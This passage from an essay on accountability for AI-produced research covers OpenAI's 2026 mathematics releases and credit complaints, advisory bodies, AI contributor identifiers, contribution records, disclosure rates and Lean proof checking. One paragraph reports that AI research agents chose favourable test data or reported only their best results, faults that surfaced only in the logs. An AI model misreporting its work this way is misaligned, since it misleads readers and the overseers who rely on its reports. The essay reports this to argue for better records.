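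Under a similar rule for journals, every paper would have an author, but it might be hard to say whether that was the scientist who wrote the request, the university that paid for the laboratory or the developer that built the agent. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), an English court held that the author of the images in a computer pool game was the man who had designed the game and written the program, because he, not the player, had made the necessary arrangements. A scientist who asks an agent for "something publishable" seems rather like the player, whereas one who specifies the mice, the doses and the comparison has done much more to arrange the study.

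Under the Act, the deemed author owns the copyright in a computer-generated work but does not have an author's usual right to be identified. British law can therefore treat someone as an author to decide who owns a text, without treating the text as an expression of that person's ideas.

Readers of research need someone who can explain the text, and the person who arranged for the study may not be able to. Alman and Vassilevska Williams can answer questions about the new 3SUM algorithm, although they had no part in setting the model to work. Journals could still borrow part of the British idea by requiring whoever arranges to publish an agent's research to ensure that someone competent answers questions about it.

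### A company or research group as the author

Research groups already publish under collective names. The RECOVERY Collaborative Group, which ran a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, did so when it reported that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen. But a writing committee of named people took responsibility for the article, and ICMJE expects each author in a group to meet its authorship criteria. If a company published a paper without naming anyone, readers would have to rely on the company itself.

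In some ways a company is well placed to answer for a paper. It can sign a licence, declare its interests and pay compensation, none of which an AI system can do at present. It can also keep the records of a study after everyone who worked on it has left. But a company can give reasons only through its staff, and if none of them understands the paper, the company does not understand it either. Moruzzi thinks appeals to collective responsibility are of limited help, because they do not remove the practical problems of having no clearly answerable agent.

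OpenAI tested this arrangement in 2026, when it published a large amount of mathematics that its models had produced.

#### The August results

In early August, OpenAI announced ten results from Astra, a model it was still testing, in a paper of nearly 250 pages. OpenAI originally said that there had been no progress on the main problems for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians were complaining about missing credit within days of the announcement.

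Steven Miller of Yeshiva University objected to a result about how tightly balls can fit together in many dimensions. He said the proof depended on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, and that the paper presented this argument as new. He thought this was deliberate and pointed to research misconduct. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge looked at a result in group theory whose key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit those ideas in the paper, but blamed the company's publicity for ignoring them.

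OpenAI corrected the announcement and replied to the magazine with a statement that began "We take responsibility". That was a suitable response to Fournier-Facio's complaint about the publicity, but Miller had complained about the paper itself. To answer him, an author would have to explain how the literature was searched, say whether they knew of the 2016 article, and revise the text to credit it.

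OpenAI put the computing cost of all ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* at $2,000. Paying an expert to spend a week on the literature behind each result would probably have cost several times as much, so a company that wants to publish quickly may be tempted to leave that work to its readers. The paper expressed the hope that mathematicians would place the results "in context". Readers often do this for important results, but the author is normally responsible for crediting the ideas that a proof uses.

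It is also unclear who should have judged Miller's accusation. If he had accused a mathematician at a university, the university could have investigated, and a journal could have published a correction whether or not she agreed. OpenAI was the author, employer and publisher, so a reader unhappy with its reply had nowhere obvious to appeal.

A similar problem arose after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. Some mathematicians were upset that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing rumours of progress by two others, Alpöge and Buckmaster. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of the University of Oxford distinguishes complaints about competition from complaints about credit and confidentiality. He notes that human mathematicians sometimes forget a conversation and later "rediscover" the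 idea, and compares this to a language model trained on the conversation. He does not allege that this happened with Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI has denied it.

Only OpenAI can check the denial thoroughly, because only OpenAI can see all the model's training data. Outsiders often cannot check a human author's denial either. But a company that wants readers to accept it as an author could let an independent investigator look at its records.

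#### The October release

OpenAI stated in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, that a newer internal model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. Mathematicians could not examine the reasoning behind most of these results until 6 October, when the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's announcement of the release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, lists "OpenAI" as its author and names no individual who will answer for the results.

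OpenAI corrected mistakes faster than most human authors, many of whom take months to correct a paper. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on a construction that the error affected. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that had needed repairs by 10 October, which they consider normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI also promised to keep every earlier version public and gave each paper its own citation details, so someone who had relied on an early version could find out what had changed.

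OpenAI did less well at vouching for the papers in the first place. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes the company's warning that some of the results without computer-checked proofs "could have issues". Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results had complete computer-checked proofs. The warning was honest, but it passed some of the risk to readers. An error in one result can also affect others in the release. One 62-page proof, about whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, depends on two other new results from the same batch. A mathematician who wanted to use it would have to check all three.

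In *Cited by AGI*, DePue counted 16,576 references to 9,399 human authors in the OpenAI model's manuscripts, or about 23 references per manuscript, so it is hard to say that the release ignored human mathematicians. But a paper can have a long bibliography and still not credit an idea where it uses it, which was Miller's complaint in August.

#### The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence

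OpenAI took some outside advice before the October release. It had approached several mathematicians about setting up an external board, and with its agreement they formed an independent group, AGMAI, instead. The group has nine members, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, and is hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, traces the group to OpenAI's response to the public statement *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. He says members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements.

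AGMAI received more than 600 replies when it asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like. Its advice, published on 29 September, says that a mathematician who fully understands a result should publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. If nobody fully understands the result, AGMAI wants the company to make each proof readable, search the literature for related ideas, and cite them even if its model found them independently.

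| AGMAI's advice | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | OpenAI said that it was important to continue. |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | It used its own GitHub repository and said that it was exploring alternatives. |
| Record all later changes | It kept earlier versions public. |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result | It published both for ten results. |
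| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | It said that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. |
| Fund work to help people understand the results, and let independent bodies distribute the money | It promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes. |

The group could influence OpenAI but could not answer for it. Its members have no decision-making power at any company, and they state that companies are responsible for their own decisions. If a reader finds an error in one of the 722 manuscripts, an adviser has no duty to explain it.

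AGMAI's advice on funding would give companies a duty that ordinary authors do not have. A mathematician who publishes a difficult proof need not pay others to study it, because she can explain it herself. A company that publishes a proof nobody understands cannot explain it, so it seems fair to ask the company to pay for the work that authors would otherwise have done. But that funding would not enable the company to answer questions about the proof in the meantime.

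Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of thirty-two mathematicians later that month, sets a standard that is harder for a company to meet. It recommends that, when authors have not clearly divided their roles, they should collectively understand the paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims. It adds that checking by computer or AI does not replace this responsibility. A company could meet this standard through its employees, since no single person has to understand everything, but not for a paper that none of them could explain.

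By this measure, OpenAI did only part of an author's job. It corrected the record promptly and gave readers some of the information they needed to judge the results. But it published papers before it was ready to vouch for all of them, and for many, probably nobody at the company could have explained the proof.

The penalties were also mild. A young mathematician who had to withdraw three papers in a day might struggle to find a job, whereas OpenAI withdrew three out of 722 and still had credit for hundreds of new results. The company could lose mathematicians' trust if this happened often, but no employee had promised readers that any particular paper was right.

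OpenAI could fix much of this by naming a mathematician to answer for each result, as the RECOVERY group named a writing committee for its article. If each mathematician could learn to explain ten of the 372 results, the company would need 38 of them. It could also publish only as many results as its mathematicians could explain and release the rest later, but readers would then have to wait for proofs that might already be correct.

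## Identifiers, contribution records and machine-checked proofs

Finding someone who can answer for each paper an AI agent writes takes people and time. Some proposals need less of both because they make the work easier to trace or the result easier to check. Van Woudenberg and colleagues list five things readers can do once they know a text's author, and these proposals could serve some of the same purposes. An identifier for AI systems would help readers follow a system's track record, and a contribution record would help them find whom to ask for reasons. A machine-checked proof helps them judge how seriously to take a result.

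### An identifier for AI scientists

Many researchers have an ORCID iD, a 16-digit number that links them to their publications, employers and grants, so that databases can tell apart two people called J. Smith. ORCID had issued more than 25 million of these by 2025, but only to humans. Vidal and Monperrus (2026), in *AICID*, propose an equivalent for AI systems, the AI Contributor Identifier. Both worked on Project Rachel, whose papers openly named an AI system as their author. But databases rely on a paper's metadata, which has no standard way to record that an author is an AI system.

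A prototype of AICID already exists. Each identifier leads to a public page, which should give at least:

- the agent's name and type;
- the model it runs on, and the version;
- the human who operates it;
- the papers, datasets and software it has produced.

To register an agent, its operator has to log in with their own ORCID iD. If one of the agent's papers contained invented data, a journal could follow the link to the operator and ask for an explanation. Publishers would include the agent's identifier in a paper's metadata, and search engines could then label the author as non-human. Vidal and Monperrus take no position on whether AI systems should be authors. Journals could use the identifier to reject papers by AI authors, or require it if they accept such papers.

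Vidal and Monperrus mainly want to stop people from passing off AI systems as human scholars. Someone could invent a dozen researchers who cite one another, build up records as peer reviewers and appear to agree on a disputed question. Vidal and Monperrus also mention an AI-generated article that appeared under the name of a real researcher, Diomidis Spinellis, without his knowledge.

AICID would do little to stop people who do this deliberately, because they would not register. If journals rejected every paper that carried an AICID, honest operators would also have a reason to leave it off. The link to a human is only as reliable as ORCID, which may check no more than an email address, so a fraudster could register an invented human and name that person as the agent's operator. AICID seems more useful for preventing honest confusion. For example, the journal editor who invited Rachel So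 to review a manuscript could have seen at once that the profile belonged to an AI system.

### When an updated system is still the same one

Resnik and colleagues oppose AI authorship but think a tracking identifier for AI agents could be useful. They compare it to the serial number of an electron microscope or a DNA sequencer. A serial number does not make a sequencer an author, but it lets a laboratory look up every study that used the machine if it misreads certain stretches of DNA. An agent's identifier could similarly help researchers find out whether papers that relied on the agent tend to share a bias or an error.

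A sequencer is usually still the same machine a year later, but an agent may have a new model, new instructions and a new memory. Resnik and colleagues leave open how to decide when an agent has become a different system. Vidal and Monperrus leave that decision to the operator. One operator might register a new identifier whenever a new model comes out, while another might see the new model as a minor change and keep the old identifier. Vidal and Monperrus add that the operator might ask the agent for its opinion.

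This gives operators a lot of control over an agent's record. Suppose an agent gets 40 of its first 1,000 analyses wrong and then, after an update, only 2 of the next 1,000. If its operator keeps the identifier, the agent's record will show 42 errors in 2,000 analyses, or about 2%, which is half the old version's error rate and ten times the new version's. If the operator registers a new identifier, the improved agent will start with no record. An operator could also shed a bad record by registering again, or keep a good one through an update that made the agent worse.

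A registry could list each version of an agent with the dates it was in use and let readers group the versions as they need, without settling whether an agent that changes is still the same agent. Someone looking for the source of invented data would compare versions, while someone who only wanted to complain would need the operator's name. If many laboratories ran the same faulty model under separate identifiers, readers could search by model.

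### Records of who did what

Even if readers know which system took part in a study, they may not know what it did. Many journals record the work of human contributors with CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which has 14 roles, such as conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, supervision and writing the original draft. *CRediT, ICMJE, and the authorship landscape* explains that a contributor may have several roles, and that each can be labelled "lead", "equal" or "supporting".

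Authors fill in CRediT statements themselves. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, studied the statements of 117,211 papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*. They warn that the statements may reflect negotiations between co-authors or the customs of a field, and do not show how much each person did in a role. They also found that co-authors shared fewer tasks after the release of ChatGPT. In teams whose members had never worked together, the share of co-authors credited with writing was 3 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022. The change is small, and the study does not show that AI caused it. But if the decline continues, fewer people on each paper will know any one task well enough to answer for it.

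The designers of CRediT had human contributors in mind, as *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) points out. An AI agent can do the work that many of the roles describe, but naming it in a role is less helpful than naming a person. If a paper lists "Formal analysis: AI agent" instead of "Formal analysis: Dr Webb", the entry doesn't tell readers whom to write to about the statistics.

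#### Four levels of AI contribution

Journals often require authors to disclose only whether they used AI, so an author who used it to check grammar can make the same disclosure as one who used it to come up with the hypothesis. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's position paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes replacing the yes-or-no disclosure with four levels.

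| Level | What the AI system does | How the paper credits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that humans specify | A citation or a mention in the methods section |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests options, and humans decide | An acknowledgement with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and humans validate them | A structured statement of what the AI contributed |
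| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and originates the core findings | An AI contributor section and a human accountability statement |

No level makes the system an author. At levels 3 and 4, named people take responsibility for particular aspects of the work. If nobody can explain how the system reached its finding, Caparelli Piochi would hold the authors accountable for how they validated it, how honest they were about the limits of that validation, and their decision to publish. This is reasonable if humans designed the validation. A chemist can run a good test of a new battery material without knowing why an AI system suggested it. But if the system also designed the test, the authors need to be able to defend the test too.

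Caparelli Piochi considers the line between assistant and collaborator the most important, but it is easy to blur. Suppose an agent proposes twenty hypotheses and a scientist picks one. The agent could be called an assistant, because the scientist decided, or a collaborator, because the idea came from the agent. A scientist who wants the credit will probably choose "assistant". A single level for a whole paper can also obscure differences between tasks, since an agent may design the experiment but only correct the grammar of the draft.

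#### A person for each contribution

Another ICML position paper, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), avoids the problem of a single label by treating each contribution separately. Authors would state which kinds of work AI did, such as suggesting hypotheses or writing code, and name the human responsible for verifying each. They would also record the agent's exact version, when they used it, its standing instructions and the settings that control how much its output varies.

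Ross King, who helped build the early robot scientists Adam and Eve, makes a similar proposal in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King 2026). He suggests a machine contribution statement that identifies the system and its version and describes its work in roles like those of CRediT. Because he thinks credit should follow intellectual contribution, he would give the system a permanent identity that other papers can cite, and record how much it did and how autonomously it acted. Human guarantors would still answer for the paper.

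To see how these ideas fit together, suppose that Dr Ortiz and Dr Webb used an agent to test whether a gut bacterium weakens a diabetes drug. Their statement might start with the agent's name, version and AICID, the dates when they used it, and Ortiz's name as its operator. It could then continue:

| Part of the study | What the agent did | Who verified it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Nothing; Ortiz proposed it | Not applicable |
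| Design | Chose the doses and divided the mice into groups | Ortiz reviewed the plan before the experiment, including how it spread the mice across cages |
| Data | Directed the robots that measured blood sugar | Webb compared 60 of the 5,000 readings with the instrument's files |
| Analysis | Chose the statistical test and left out three samples | Webb reran the analysis with and without the three samples |
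| References | Found 48 papers | Ortiz confirmed that they exist, but nobody checked that they support the text |

Readers know to write to Webb about the three missing samples and to read a reference before relying on it. They can also work out what the checks might have missed. For example, if the agent had invented ten of the 5,000 readings, Webb's comparison would have had a nearly 90% chance of missing all ten. Readers could not calculate this from a general assurance that the authors had "reviewed all AI output".

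*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a record can show that an AI system was involved without showing who takes responsibility for its judgements. The last column helps by giving a name, but Webb might have agreed to be named without really understanding the statistical test. King also wants institutions to draw up a "responsibility map" before an agent starts work, specifying who may authorise each kind of experiment, who can stop the agent, who verifies its conclusions and who investigates failures. If a laboratory decided these things only after discovering an error, the blame might fall on its most junior member.

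#### Automatic records

Ortiz and Webb could write their table from memory, but that would be impossible for an agent that tried 10,000 versions of an experiment overnight. Mo therefore wants research software to record each instruction, output and decision as the work proceeds. In a test Mo cites of two AI systems that write research papers, some faults, such as choosing favourable test data or reporting only the best results, were easy to overlook in the papers. The researchers needed the logs and code to detect them.

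Mo describes such records as a substitute for the social pressure that keeps human researchers honest. People who give unreliable explanations lose their reputations, but an agent has no reputation to lose, so investigators need evidence of what it did. Logs provide that evidence only if somebody reads them, and nobody can read everything an agent logs in two weeks. Mo suggests automatic checks for routine matters, human inspection of random samples, and full review of the most important claims. Mo also acknowledges that detailed logs cost money to store, may expose private data, and could burden small laboratories.

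### How often authors disclose AI use

Most of these records depend on authors disclosing that they used AI, and few do. Since April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group has required authors to say whether they used it. In *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) found that authors disclosed AI use in only 5.7% of 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals in 2024. In earlier surveys, 28% to 76% of researchers said that they used AI. A preprint of the study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, reports that 87% of those who disclosed AI use had used it to improve their writing. Only 31 of the 1,431 manuscripts with disclosures listed data analysis as a use.

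Disclosure rates at the JAMA Network were lower still. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use in 2,257 (2.7%) of the 82,829 manuscripts submitted to the network's 13 journals between September 2023 and May 2025. The rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% over that time. MedPage Today's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) reported a longer count, up to October 2025, of more than 105,000 manuscripts. The overall rate was 3.3%, rising to nearly 6% by the end. Both disclosure and use have probably increased since then.

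The gap between the surveys and the declarations makes authors look less honest than they are. Someone who used AI for one paper out of five would say yes in a survey but have nothing to declare on the other four. Many journals also don't require authors to disclose help with grammar and spelling, as Matsubara (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*.

Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, made a fairer comparison by checking the same papers for both AI use and disclosure. They ran a commercial detector on 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025. The detector flagged 195 as containing AI-generated text, and only six of these (3.1%) disclosed that AI had helped with the writing. Detectors make mistakes, and this one flagged up to 2.2% of articles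 a month even before AI writing tools became popular. The JAMA Network also didn't require disclosure until August 2023. But even if half of the flagged articles were false alarms or predated the rule, only about 6% of the rest disclosed AI use.

Disclosure rates outside medicine may be lower. In about 75,000 papers published since 2023, He and Bu found 76 that disclosed AI use, or roughly 0.1%. AI use grew about as quickly in journals with an AI policy as in those without one.

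Authors have some reason not to disclose AI use. Matsubara notes that journals rarely explain how they treat a disclosure, so authors may fear that reviewers will mark down a well-written paper if they know AI helped. A promise not to penalize disclosure, like the one Jackson and colleagues give at the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, should help if authors believe it. At the JAMA Network, authors disclosed AI use more often in manuscripts that they withdrew or that editors rejected before review than in those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. Authors who write weaker papers may simply use AI more, so this does not mean that editors penalized disclosure. Roy Perlis, who led the study, told MedPage Today that AI use was "absolutely underreported" and that journals have to trust authors to be honest.

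With so little disclosure, readers learn almost nothing when a paper does not mention AI. Suppose authors used AI for 30 of every 100 papers and disclosed it in 6. Of the 94 papers with no disclosure, 24 would still have involved AI, so a reader who saw no disclosure would lower her estimate that AI was involved only from 30% to about 26%.

Missing disclosures could also distort the track records that identifiers are meant to provide. Authors who disclose an agent's work may also be the ones who check it most carefully and catch many of its errors before publication. The agent's record would then consist mostly of well-checked papers, making the agent look safer than it is for a scientist who doesn't check its work. Automatic logs alone would not solve this, because an author who hides an agent's work can leave out its logs too. Journals could rely less on disclosure by asking every author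 for data and code, whether or not the author mentions AI.

### Proofs that readers can check for themselves

In mathematics, readers can sometimes check a result without relying on anybody's honesty. With the proof-checking program Lean, this works as follows:

1. Somebody writes the theorem in Lean's formal language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in the same language.
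3. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the definitions, the axioms and results that it has already checked. If a step does not follow, the kernel rejects the proof.
4. Readers can download the files and run the same check on their own computers.

To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can call the numbers 2*m* and 2*n* and show that their sum is twice another whole number, *m* + *n*. The proof checker Lean confirms that 2*m* + 2*n* equals 2(*m* + *n*). Its check is the same whether a professor, a student or a language model supplied *m* + *n*.

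Readers still have to trust the kernel, but it is much smaller than most proofs people want to check, and many experts have examined it. Readers also need to know that the author has not assumed the result as an extra axiom or left a gap. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the list includes Lean's placeholder for an unfinished step if the author used it.

To explain why the source of a proof matters so little, Mo cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who separated how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it. The chemist August Kekulé said he found the structure of benzene in a dream, but chemists accepted it because of the evidence. More recently, neural networks found patterns in data about knots that suggested new conjectures. Mathematicians then proved them, so nobody had to understand the networks' reasoning to accept the theorems.

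A mathematician can therefore rely on a stranger's machine-checked proof without knowing the stranger's record. This is especially useful when a company publishes hundreds of results at once, as OpenAI did in October 2026. Readers can use the results that have complete machine-checked proofs without trusting the company's own checks.

#### What Lean does not check

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Some of its conventions are surprising. With ordinary whole numbers, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, and in its standard library dividing any number by zero gives zero. These conventions are convenient and harmless to people who know them, but they could lead a careless author to prove something he didn't intend.

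A mistake in a definition can make a machine-checked proof useless. Suppose a paper claims that every network of a certain kind has a short route between any two points. If the paper mistakenly defines that kind of network so that none can exist, Lean will still accept the theorem, because a statement about every member of an empty group is automatically true. A theorem about a fast algorithm also means little if its definitions count searching an enormous table as a single step.

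Somebody who knows the subject therefore has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, and the reader does not have to be an author. For an important result, two people could write the formal statement separately and use Lean to prove that their versions are equivalent. They might still share a misunderstanding, but that is less likely than one person having it. Whoever confirms that the formal statement matches the paper's claim is accountable for that judgement, as for any other.

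Lean also does not check who had an idea first. It would accept a proof copied from somebody else's work, or a new proof of a century-old theorem. When Steven Miller complained that an OpenAI paper had presented his argument as new, a machine-checked proof could not have resolved his complaint, because he was not saying the argument was wrong. Authors and reviewers still have to search the literature and give credit.

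Most research outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean, because it depends on what happened in the physical world. King distinguishes an event in the laboratory, its measurement, the processed data and the scientific claim. Software can help check the later steps, for instance by rerunning an analysis to confirm that the published figures follow from the measurements. But the right analysis can run without error on the wrong file or on readings from a broken instrument.

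Even a complete log may not show what happened. A robot may log a command to dispense 100 microlitres of a drug but dispense nothing. King points out that a balance, a camera or a flow sensor would provide better evidence. A balance, however, could not reveal that the tube contained the wrong drug.

King wants readers to be able to trace a conclusion back through the analysis, the raw measurements, the samples and the state of the instrument to the decision to run the experiment. In the diabetes drug study, this would let Webb find out which cage each mouse had come from, if someone had recorded it. Another laboratory would probably still have to repeat the experiment with different mice to find out whether the bacterium weakens the drug.
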